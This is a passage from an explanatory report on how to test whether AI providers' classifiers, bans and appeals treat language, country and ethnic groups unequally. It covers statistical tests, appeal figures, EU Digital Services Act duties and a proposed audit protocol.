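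The provider used the same 50% threshold for everyone, but the outcome test would wrongly indicate that it flags B's members on weaker evidence, because A had more blatant offenders. The bias Becker had in mind shows up among borderline accounts, whereas a hit rate averages over all flagged accounts, including the clear-cut cases. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The flaw can also hide real bias. Suppose the provider's threshold is 50% for A and 30% for B, and B is now the group with the blatant offenders. A's 1,000 flagged accounts all have a 60% risk. Of B's 1,000, 500 have a 90% risk and 500 have a 35% risk. B's hit rate is 62.5%, slightly better than A's 60%, although the provider has flagged 500 members of B whose risk was below the threshold for A.

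The outcome test may have given the wrong answer about police in Raleigh, North Carolina. They searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. According to the outcome test, the police were biased against white drivers. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) estimated the search thresholds and reached the opposite conclusion, finding that officers searched Black drivers at a 6% risk of carrying contraband and white drivers at 9%. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of white drivers. These searches usually find contraband, which would raise the hit rate for Black drivers even if officers also searched many other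 Black drivers on weak evidence.

### Estimating the threshold

In their threshold test, Simoiu and colleagues assume that each stopped driver has some risk of carrying contraband and that officers search everyone whose risk exceeds a threshold, which may differ by race and by police department. They also assume that a search of someone with a 20% risk succeeds 20% of the time. They then estimate the thresholds and the spread of risk in each group that best reproduce the recorded search rates and hit rates.

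Each group in each department has three unknown quantities: its average risk, how widely risk varies, and the threshold. The records contain only a search rate and a hit rate for each. With four groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations, so many different answers would fit equally well. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the risk in a group and department depends on one effect for the group and another for the department. They also make mild assumptions about which values are plausible.

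They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments.

| Drivers | Share searched | Share of searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers differ by only three points, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. Asian drivers have a lower hit rate than Black drivers, yet their threshold is close to that of white drivers. To check that the test doesn't find discrimination everywhere, the researchers replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season, and the thresholds barely differed between days or between seasons.

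The test still depends heavily on its assumptions. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% and 44% of those searched. These figures fit a search threshold of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which is bias against red drivers. If risk varies more widely among blue drivers, the figures fit equally well with thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue, which is bias against blue drivers. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) object that the results are sensitive to the form of the model and that the data alone can't settle them. Their objection carries some weight because Goel helped invent the test. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that using the test properly takes considerable statistical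 knowledge.

A provider would need something in place of police departments, such as countries or products, and at least three groups of users. With only two groups, there are more unknowns than observations no matter how many countries or products are included, so the estimates would depend partly on the assumptions about plausible values.

The test can also mislead when violations differ in seriousness. Officers might reasonably search on weaker evidence when they suspect cocaine than when they suspect marijuana, and the North Carolina records did not include the suspected offence. Likewise, if a provider uses a lower threshold for weapons than for spam, and more of one group's flags concern weapons, that group will seem to face a harsher standard. A provider should therefore run the test separately for each kind of violation, although this leaves less data for each test.

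### A simpler test, and a more direct one

Gaebler and Goel propose combining two rates that any agency already has, which are how often it flags each group and how often those flags are correct. If a provider flags one group more often than another and those flags are correct less often, Gaebler and Goel conclude that the first group faces a lower threshold for being flagged. If only one of these is true, the test is inconclusive.

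Suppose the provider flags group B more often than group A, but B's hit rate is lower. If B is generally less risky than A, an equal or stricter threshold would lead the provider to flag B less often, so B's threshold must be lower. If B is generally riskier, an equal or stricter threshold would give B a higher hit rate, so B's threshold must again be lower. One of these two cases must hold, so researchers don't need to know which group is riskier.

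Gaebler and Goel applied this test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches and 32 against Hispanic people. The outcome test alone suggested that about a third of the agencies had been harder on white people than on Black people, a result that conflicts with most other research.

The combined test is inconclusive for the notes on X. Users proposed more notes on Republicans' posts than on Democrats' posts, but the notes on Republicans' posts were also rated helpful more often (10.4% compared with 6.8%), so the test does not show a double standard in either direction.

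The reasoning assumes that as risk rises, each group's share of the accounts at that level only rises or only falls. Gaebler and Goel found this roughly true in data on lending, law school, bail and police searches. But the assumption can fail if one group is much easier to judge than the other, and an AI provider's classifiers may well be more accurate in English than in Arabic. The classifiers would then give many English accounts very high or very low scores and most Arabic accounts scores in the middle.

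In the invented example, both groups face the same 50% threshold. If the provider flagged 2% of A and 1% of B, the test would correctly be inconclusive, because B has a lower hit rate but also fewer flags. If it flagged 3% of B instead, the test would wrongly indicate a double standard.

A provider can avoid much of this by reviewing the accounts that barely passed its threshold. In the example, the flagged accounts nearest to 50% have a 60% risk in both groups, so reviewers would find that about six in ten of them had broken the rules in each group. This works if the provider uses a numerical score, though outside researchers rarely have access to one. The review would also reveal when the same threshold is in effect stricter for one group, as when the same toxicity score means different things in Portuguese and French.

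None of these tests would catch every kind of skew, because they only check whether the provider uses weaker evidence against one group. In the example, 370 of the accounts flagged in B are innocent, compared with 250 in A. If the groups are the same size and break the rules equally often, B's innocent members get about 50% more flags, even if the provider applies the same standard to everyone. This might happen because the classifier is less accurate in B's language. The tests also can't detect when the provider hardly examines a group. As in the earlier coverage example, that group's hit rate can be the same as everyone else's while most of its violators go unnoticed.

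### Random audit samples

A provider can review a random sample of accounts, including those its system never flagged. Reviewers decide which of these accounts broke the rules, and the provider checks which of the violators its system had caught. This gives an estimate of each group's violation rate and of the share of its violators that the system caught.

The rarer violations are, the more accounts a provider has to review to estimate the catch rate. If 1% of a group's accounts break the rules, a random audit sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 violators. If the system had flagged 80 of them, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. At ten minutes an account, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours, most of a year's work for one person, and the provider would have to repeat the audit for every group. If only 0.1% of accounts break the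 rules, the same precision takes 100,000 reviews, or about eight years of work.

Random audits are practical for the IRS partly because mistakes on tax returns are common, especially among people who claim the credits it worries about. Random samples are of little use for the rarest dangers. If ten accounts in a million belong to people who want to build a biological weapon, a random sample of 100,000 accounts will contain one of them on average.

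The provider can save some work by sampling suspicious accounts more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose 980,000 accounts have no flag and 2,000 of them broke the rules. Of these violators, 1,600 are among the 40,000 accounts with medium scores, and 400 are among the 940,000 with low scores. A plain random sample of 10,000 would find about 20 violators. If the provider instead samples 5,000 accounts from each group, it will find about 200 violators in the medium group and two in the low one. Each medium-scoring account in the sample represents eight accounts, and each low-scoring one represents 188. The estimate still comes to about 2,000, with roughly a third less uncertainty than the plain random sample would give.

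Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two low-scoring violators, because finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate by 188. A classifier that can't read a language will give low scores to many violators who use it. So this shortcut helps least with the languages where a provider most needs to know how many violators it is missing.

Random audits also reduce users' privacy. In a group where 1% break the rules, 99 of every 100 people whose conversations the reviewers read will have done nothing wrong, and nothing in their accounts will have prompted the review. A language model could do the first reading, as in Anthropic's Clio study, but it might make the same mistakes as the classifier it is checking. The sample would also exclude customers with zero data retention.

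The false-flag rate is much cheaper to estimate, because the provider only has to review a sample of the accounts it flagged.

### Reviewing bans again without knowing the verdict

All these methods depend on an accurate record of who broke the rules. Gaebler and Goel note that their test needs unbiased outcomes, and think police records of contraband probably qualify, because officers either find drugs or they don't. But deciding whether a conversation was a scam or a joke takes judgment. If the reviewer who misreads Palestinian Arabic also decides whether the ban was correct, the misread accounts will count as hits and the group's hit rate will be misleadingly high.

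In a blind re-review, new reviewers judge an account without knowing whether it was banned. The provider would draw a random sample of bans from each group and mix in accounts that it had examined but not banned, so the reviewers couldn't assume every user had broken the rules. It would remove names, countries, payment details and the original reviewer's notes from the files. Two people would judge each account independently, and at least one of them would be fluent in the user's language.

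Having two reviewers matters because some apparent errors are cases on which reviewers disagree. Suppose they disagree about 15% of Arabic accounts and 5% of English ones. Some of the Arabic bans may be wrong, but the provider can't be sure which. It could reasonably ban only when both reviewers agree, at least for minor violations.

The provider can't hide from a reviewer that a conversation is in Arabic without translating it, which would remove the nuances that a fluent reader is there to catch. For location bans, hiding the user's country would hide the evidence, so the provider would have to test these bans separately, for example by inviting a random sample of banned users to show where they live. A re-review also won't reveal that a rule is itself unfair to one group, because the second reviewer will apply the same rule.

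### What appeals can show

Appeal figures are the only evidence of wrongful bans that any AI provider regularly publishes. Anthropic has reported how many banned users appealed and how many bans it reversed, starting with its figures for late 2024.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
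| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the latest period, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. If the extra ten million bans had affected only scripted accounts whose operators never appeal, appeals would have stayed near 52,000. Either many of the extra bans affected people who wanted their accounts back, or the operators of fake accounts also appeal in bulk.

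Anthropic does not explain why the overturn rate tripled. It may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them. The kinds of bans may also have changed. Identity checks began in April 2026, and a user banned over a doubtful location can sometimes settle an appeal with a document, while someone banned for the content of a conversation has to argue about what it meant.

These figures don't give a reliable range for the number of wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. Applying the 10.6% overturn rate to all 11.4 million bans gives 1.2 million, but users with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, which would make that estimate too high. On the other hand, some wrongly banned users never appeal, and others lose an appeal they should have won. The 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed aren't quite a minimum either, since it may have reversed some to give people who had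 broken a rule a second chance.

Comparing overturn rates between groups is just as risky, because the rates depend on who appeals. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts in each of two groups, and 1,000 of the bans in each are wrong. In both groups, 5% of the rightly banned users appeal, which makes 450 appeals. Half of the wrongly banned users in the first group appeal, but only a tenth in the second, perhaps because the appeal form is in English. Even if the provider decides every appeal correctly, it will overturn 500 of 950 bans appealed in the first group (53%) and 100 of 550 in the second (18%). The first group's overturn rate is nearly three times as high, even though both groups had the same number of wrongful bans. The second group is worse off, because 900 of its wrongly banned users remain banned, compared with 500 in the first.

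Social media companies reverse far more of the decisions that users contest. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that online platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of 165 million contested decisions in two years. Independent out-of-court dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they resolved.

This doesn't show that AI providers make fewer mistakes. The European figures include posts that a platform removed or made harder to find, and it may be easier to admit a mistake about one post than about an entire account. The reviewed cases are also highly selected. Independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases involving the major platforms, while the platforms had rejected around 115 million appeals, so only very determined users get that far. Still, the 52% suggests that a company's decision to uphold its own ban isn't strong evidence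 that the ban was right. Banned Claude users appeal to the same Safeguards team that designs the detection.

A small random sample would be more informative than all 398,000 appeals. Suppose Anthropic had picked 400 of the 11 million unappealed bans at random, re-reviewed them blind and found 12 to be wrong. That would be 3%, and allowing for chance, the true rate would probably be between about 1.7% and 5.2%, or 190,000 to 570,000 wrongful bans. The range is wide, but it would have a known margin of error, which the appeals can't provide.

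### Gaps that appear by chance

Ranking languages by a provider's error rates will put some language last even if the provider treats them all alike. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%, testing 100 cases in each. On average, the best and worst languages differed by 9.2 percentage points, purely because of chance in which cases were drawn. For example, one language might score 6% and another 15%.

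The gap shrinks slowly as the sample grows, and it grows with the number of languages.

| Cases per language | Two languages | Ten languages | Twenty languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

The bootstrap, the usual way of putting a margin of error on such a gap, gives unreliable ranges. It redraws cases from the data many times to see how much the result varies. But the worst score minus the best can never be negative, and in simulations where the true gap was zero, the ranges never included zero. When the true gap was ten points, ranges that should have included it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

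Sabadin and colleagues recommend comparing the observed gap with the gap that chance alone would produce. A provider can pool all its reviewed cases, randomly reassign them to the languages while keeping the number for each language the same, and measure the new gap. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large a gap to expect if language makes no difference. With ten languages and 100 cases each, an observed gap of ten points would be unremarkable, while a gap of 25 points would be strong evidence of a problem.

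Linked cases have to stay together when cases are divided up. If one scam operation ran 80 of the 100 banned accounts sampled in a language, a single decision about that operation determines the outcome of 80 cases, so the sample contains much less information than 100 independent cases would. The figures on Anthropic's hub are counts of accounts, so anyone sampling from its bans would first have to work out which accounts belonged to the same person.

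Sabadin and colleagues estimate that, at an error rate of 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language that is ten points worse than the rest, and about 800 to detect a five-point difference. For wrongful bans, 800 cases in each of 20 languages means 16,000 reviews, which a large provider could manage. Testing for missed violators is much harder, because only real violators count as cases. If 1% of accounts break the rules, finding 200 violators takes about 20,000 randomly chosen accounts in each language, or 400,000 across all 20. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

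## How an audit of a provider's bans could be run

All the tests above compare groups, so an auditor first needs to know which group each account belongs to. Providers rarely ask users about ethnicity or religion, but an auditor can use several other labels.

| Label | Where it comes from | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Software that identifies the language of each message | Many people use several languages, and several communities can share one |
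| Country | Internet address, phone number or billing address | VPNs hide it, and emigrants keep old numbers and cards |
| Plan | Billing records | Rarely wrong, but reveals little about the user |
| Ethnicity or religion, self-reported | A voluntary survey | Few people answer, and those who do may be unusual |
| Ethnicity, estimated | Names and places compared with census figures | Nicknames mislead it, and its errors don't average out |

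Language is a good label for testing classifiers because the text they classify also shows which language it is in. But grouping users by language can hide problems that affect only some speakers of that language. An auditor who put all Arabic speakers in one group could miss the errors that BSR suspected in Palestinian Arabic.

The country in a provider's records is a poor label for testing location bans. The provider infers it from phone numbers, cards and connections, so an audit that reuses those records repeats the provider's mistakes. It would count an emigrant in Tbilisi with a Russian phone number and card as a user in Russia, and the ban as correct. Passports and proof of address would settle more cases. But Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm who people are, so it would probably need users' consent to use their passports for an audit.

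A user's plan matters because it can create a gap in ban rates between countries. Suppose a provider bans 2% of free accounts and 0.2% of paid ones everywhere. The ban rate will be 1.8% in a country where 90% of accounts are free and 1.1% in a country where half are free. An auditor should therefore compare users on the same plan as well as all users.

Asking users is the most direct way to learn their ethnicity, but asking after bans have happened can skew the results. Suppose two groups each have a ban rate of 2%, and 10% of users typically answer a survey. If 30% of the banned users in one group answer because they are angry, that group will appear to have a ban rate of 5.8%. Asking a random sample of new users at sign-up avoids this problem, because nobody knows yet who will be banned.

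### Estimating ethnicity from names and places

Researchers can also estimate the probability that each person belongs to an ethnic group, as in the study of IRS audits. They can then count people in proportion to that probability or assign each person to the more likely group.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues explained in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) how both methods can be inaccurate. The weighted count is accurate if members of the group fare the same as other people with similar names and addresses, but it understates the gap if they fare worse. Assigning people to groups can overstate or understate the gap. In American mortgage data it generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on the cut-off used to assign people.

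Suppose 10,000 users live in district X, where 80% of them belong to a minority, and 10,000 live in district Y, where 20% do. The auditor knows only each user's district. The table gives the gap in ban rates between minority users and others, in percentage points.

| What the provider does | True gap | Gap if the auditor assigns each user to the likelier group | Gap if the auditor weights by probability |
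|---|---|---|---|
| Bans 3% of minority users and 1% of others in both districts | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Bans 3% of everyone in X and 1% of everyone in Y | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Kallus, Mao and Zhou later showed, in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, that data like these usually fit a range of gaps. For rare events such as bans, the range can be too wide to be useful. In the first row, 400 users lose their accounts. The district totals would be the same whether all 400 or none of them belonged to the minority, so the gap could be anything from four points against the minority to four points in its favour. Assumptions about how a provider treats similar people can narrow the range, but it is safer to collect the true group of a few thousand users and measure how far off the estimate is, as the IRS researchers did with voter records.

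### EU rules on sensitive data

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids companies to process data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Language, country and subscription plan are ordinary personal data. Estimating users' ethnicity probably falls under the rule too, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal such a trait indirectly. In that case, from Lithuania, the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation.

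The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, let providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if this was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. Providers had to keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them after correcting the bias. This provision probably doesn't help much with auditing bans, because software that flags chatbot accounts doesn't seem to be high-risk under the act, and an outside auditor would count as another party. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the provision to other AI systems, so a provider would have to check the act's amended text.

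The simplest lawful design is to audit by language, country and plan, and to study ethnicity only among volunteers who consent.

### Who could run the audit

| Who | What they can measure | What they can't | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Every stage, for every group it can label | It can't give outsiders much reason to trust the result | The findings could become evidence in a lawsuit |
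| A hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Anything the client withholds | Breach of confidentiality or of users' privacy |
| A regulator | Any records it has the power to demand | Usually whether bans are right, since it checks compliance with a law | Court challenges to its demands |
| Vetted researchers in the EU | The provider's data on risks that the law covers | Smaller services | Disputes over trade secrets and data security |
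| Outsiders with test accounts | How the provider treats accounts that differ in one respect | Rare errors | Breach of the provider's terms |
| Outsiders with donated ban notices | The reasons that users receive | Error rates | Mishandling donors' sensitive data |

Only the provider has the conversations of users it never flagged, so outsiders cannot measure what share of misuse it catches unless it cooperates or a law forces it to. The provider also has a reason not to audit itself, because if it found that it wrongly banned Arabic speakers twice as often as others, those users could use the finding to sue.

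A hired auditor depends on the client for data. BSR, for example, which Meta hired, had no data on how often users of each language broke Meta's rules. A contract for an audit of bans should therefore guarantee the auditor a random sample of unflagged accounts and the right to publish its findings.

Outsiders can audit a provider without its permission by opening test accounts. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers from an account registered to an invented 13-year-old in Ireland. OpenAI replied to one report within two weeks. This method works well when 20 attempts are enough, but wrongful bans are probably much rarer than unanswered reports. If a provider wrongly banned one in 1,000 accounts in one group and two in 1,000 in another, researchers would need about 23,500 test accounts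 per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and that many accounts would look like a spam operation to the provider.

Using test accounts could also break a provider's terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid users from automatically extracting data or output and from bypassing protective measures. A researcher who scripts thousands of conversations would probably break the first rule, and one who hides their location to get past a check might break the second.

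Collecting donated ban notices is cheaper. Meduza did this informally when it gathered complaints from Russian passport holders, and it found a lead that no provider had disclosed. But donated notices come only from people who were banned, so they can't be used to calculate ban rates. Researchers could solve this by recruiting a panel before anyone loses an account. With 20,000 volunteers in each of two groups, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ban rates of 1% and 1.3%. Volunteers could agree to give their ethnicity, and EU residents could use their right to a copy of their data to find out more about a ban. Researchers would still have to judge volunteers' conduct from whatever conversations they shared, because the panel itself would show only who was banned.

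Independent appeal bodies could provide better evidence because they review individual cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services whose users can bring disputes to it, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, but none is an AI assistant. Even on these services, the centre rarely receives the content it needs to review a suspended account independently.

### What changes for ChatGPT

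On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search features averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service under the act's strictest rules, so those rules don't apply to Claude.

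The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the Act, while The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* gives the deadline as the end of December. The table lists the duties that matter most for an audit of bans.

| Duty under the act | Does it apply to ChatGPT? | Use for an audit of bans |
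|---|---|---|
| Publish counts of restrictions | Already | EU totals for account terminations |
| Assess systemic risks every year | From January 2027 | Could cover discrimination in enforcement |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | From January 2027 | Checks whether OpenAI meets its duties |
| Give vetted researchers access to data | From January 2027 | Could provide samples of bans |
| Publish user numbers for each EU country | From January 2027 | Provides a total to divide bans by |
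| Publish accuracy and moderator numbers by language | No | None, unless OpenAI volunteers them |

The last row shows a gap in the law. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires only very large online *platforms* to report accuracy and staffing figures for each official EU language. The reporting templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) also limit these rows to platforms.

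Under a weaker rule in the same regulation, all providers should, where possible, describe how the accuracy of their automated tools varies between groups, such as demographic categories. A provider can easily reply that this isn't possible, but OpenAI has already measured accuracy by language. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes a new moderation model that improved on the old one in 98% of the languages tested. In nine languages other than English, including Polish and Vietnamese, it beat the old model's performance in English. OpenAI used a version of this technology to check shared ChatGPT conversations and custom versions of ChatGPT, among other things. The report gives no error rates, but publishing a table of them would take little extra work.

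OpenAI's spreadsheets for 2025 follow the Commission's templates, which have a separate row for complaints about suspended or terminated accounts and record how many of these decisions the company reversed. Outsiders can use this row to work out how often bans of EU users are overturned on appeal. The templates also have rows for fully automated decisions. They require a breakdown by country for government orders and user numbers but not for bans, so from next year a reader should be able to look up how many people use ChatGPT in Greece, but not how many of them OpenAI has banned.

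### Whether bans outside search count

The new duties seem to cover most bans of ordinary ChatGPT users, though it is unclear how far they cover bans for conduct unrelated to search, such as writing malware. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a whole, calling it a "hybrid service", and gained powers to investigate related systems where applicable. Someone whose ChatGPT account is terminated also loses access to search through that account. The act requires the risk assessment to consider content moderation, the enforcement of terms, and regional and linguistic differences. OpenAI's 2025 report covers all of ChatGPT, plus custom GPTs, a developer forum and the Sora video generator.

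OpenAI counts only users of "ChatGPT search" towards the threshold, so it could argue that the stricter duties apply only to search. It is even less certain that they cover business accounts and the API.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argued before the designation that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform. They reasoned that it is a hosting service under the act because it stores users' prompts at their request, and also an online platform because paying users can publish custom GPTs for others. Others had objected that the model, not the user, writes the text, but Lorente and Gardhouse replied that users write the prompts and the instructions for custom GPTs.

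EU law requires hosting services to give reasons when they terminate an account over its content. Online platforms must also handle complaints and accept outside dispute bodies, and OpenAI says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" in this way. If the European Commission also designated ChatGPT as a very large platform, OpenAI would have to publish how accurate its moderation is in each EU language. But the Commission has designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, and nobody outside the company knows how many people use custom GPTs.

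The act's duties to give reasons and handle complaints concern restrictions on what users write or upload, so a provider could argue that they don't cover bans based on where a user lives.

### What regulators, auditors and researchers can demand

The act (Council of the EU, 2022) lets the Commission inspect the offices of designated services, order access to their databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts to help. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules and up to 1% for giving misleading information. In principle, the Commission could order OpenAI to hand over a random sample of bans in Arabic and hire native speakers to review it.

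So far it has used these powers on other topics. The consultancy KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information under the act, most about systemic risks, which had led to 15 investigations. Three of those had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. The same officials would have to divide their time between wrongful bans at a chatbot company and cases about harm to children and illegal goods.

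The annual audit may reveal little about OpenAI's bans. OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor, who must be independent and will have access to its data. The auditor checks whether OpenAI meets its duties under the act, including the duty to enforce its terms objectively and with regard to users' fundamental rights. The auditor could test this by reviewing bans again, or could simply check that OpenAI has a written procedure. OpenAI must publish the audit report and its risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit, but can remove confidential information. The first of these may not appear until 2028.

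Giving researchers access to the company's data could provide the most useful evidence. Researchers apply to the regulator in the company's EU home country, which for OpenAI is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and protect the data. Their project must study a systemic risk in the EU, and discrimination in enforcement seems to qualify. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change a request that threatened its security or trade secrets, but it would have to propose another way to provide the data. A request for 800 random bans in each language, with the original reasons and the conversations behind them, would test both the rules and the company's willingness to cooperate. Researchers would probably have to read the conversations on OpenAI's systems.

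### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company voluntarily let three outside groups study its usage data through Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly called Clio. A Stanford lab studied how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford lab studied how users feel during conversations, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding agents save. Anthropic believes it is the first AI company to let outsiders run public, independent studies of its usage data.

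Each group of researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They received only categories and totals. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the samples came from Free, Pro and Max users and excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. The coding sample also excluded people who had not agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

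Anthropic could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules, but otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study, mainly those describing how users got around its safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading answers. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

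None of the groups looked at flags or bans. The tool could technically report flags by language, because it already records the language of each conversation and accepts other facts computed by ordinary software. Anthropic could add whether a safety classifier flagged the conversation. In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues reported that the tool sorted invented test conversations with similar accuracy across languages.

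The sample would have to be larger, or chosen differently. In a random sample of 250,000 conversations, a language with 0.5% of the traffic would account for 1,250. If classifiers flagged 0.5% of those, there would be about six flags. Collecting 200 flags would take 40,000 conversations in that language, or eight million drawn from all traffic. At the 2024 cost of about $49 per 100,000 conversations, the eight million would cost about $3,900. If the provider selected conversations by language first, it would need only the 40,000, which would cost about $20.

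Other limits are harder to overcome. The tool doesn't support analysis by geography, so it couldn't test location bans. It examines conversations rather than accounts, which are what providers ban. It is also poor at finding rare behaviour. Anthropic advises against using the size of its open-ended categories to measure how common a harm is. A fixed question, such as whether a conversation breaks a particular rule, would give more reliable counts. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users behind each published category, which protects privacy but could remove languages with few users from the results. Its right to withhold information that helps rule-breakers might cover flag rates too, since a scammer could use them to choose the language with the weakest monitoring.

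Most importantly, Claude would be judging other Claude models, which may share its mistakes. The pilot's researchers could not check for such errors because they never saw the Claude conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. An audit of bans therefore needs people who can read some of the conversations.

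### A protocol for one provider

The following audit would cover ten languages at one provider. It assumes that an outside team works on the provider's systems and has the right to publish its findings.

**The audit team defines the groups before looking at any results.** It labels each account with the language of most of its messages, its plan, and the country indicated by signals recorded before any flag. It merges accounts that one operator controls, so that a scam network with 5,000 accounts counts once. It also chooses the main comparisons in advance, because testing hundreds will turn up an alarming gap by chance.

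The team then counts how many accounts in each group reach each stage, with a separate count for each reason for a ban. The numbers here are invented.

| Stage | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Scored by software | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 1,900 |
| Read by a reviewer | 475 | 950 |
| Banned | 380 | 760 |
| Still banned after appeals | 370 | 750 |

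Users of language B lose their accounts twice as often. In both languages, reviewers read half of the flags and ban 80% of the users whose flags they read, so the whole gap arises at the flagging stage. The team now knows to examine the classifier, but does not yet know whether the classifier misreads B or B's users break the rules more often. Nobody has to read a conversation for this step, so a provider could publish the table every six months with almost no loss of privacy.

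For each language, the team randomly draws 800 bans made under the usage policy and mixes in 200 accounts that the software examined but nobody banned. Two native speakers judge whether each account broke the policy, without knowing whether it was banned. If they find that 40 of the 800 bans were wrong, the estimated rate of wrongful bans is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3.7% and 6.7%.

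Location bans need a separate check, because conversations rarely prove where a user lives. The team could invite 400 banned users to show proof of residence. Suppose 120 reply, and 90 of them prove that they live in a supported country. Then at least 22.5% of the 400 bans were wrong. If everyone who didn't reply also lived in a supported country, the figure would be 92.5%. The team could narrow this range by following up with the people who didn't reply, for example by offering them a few months' free use.

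To find violators the provider missed, a language model other than the provider's own reads 20,000 random unflagged accounts in each language and picks out the 1,000 most concerning. Native speakers read those, plus 1,000 chosen at random from the remaining 19,000. Suppose they find 72 violators in the first group and none in the second. The 19,000 could still include up to about 57 violators, so the full sample for that language contains between 72 and about 129.

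In a language with a million unflagged accounts, this means roughly 3,600 to 6,500 missed violators. If the provider caught 8,000 in the same period, its catch rate is about 55% to 69%. Allowing for chance in the original draw of 20,000 widens that range slightly. The estimate is still precise enough to tell a language with a catch rate of 60% from one with 20%.

**The team can run paired prompts.** Native speakers write 1,000 harmless requests that resemble violations, and the team runs each one through the classifier in English and in another language, such as Swahili. The speakers should write half of the requests in the other language first, because translations from English rarely contain local slang. Suppose the classifier flags 15 requests only in English, 35 only in Swahili, and five in both. If language made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 35 would occur less than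 1% of the time. The team can also change one detail, such as a name or a mention of a mosque, and keep the rest of the request the same. A second set of harmful requests would test whether the classifier misses more violations in some languages.

This step uses no user data, but the requests are the team's own guesses about what people write. The step tests the classifier directly, without needing a ban, which outsiders with test accounts can't do.

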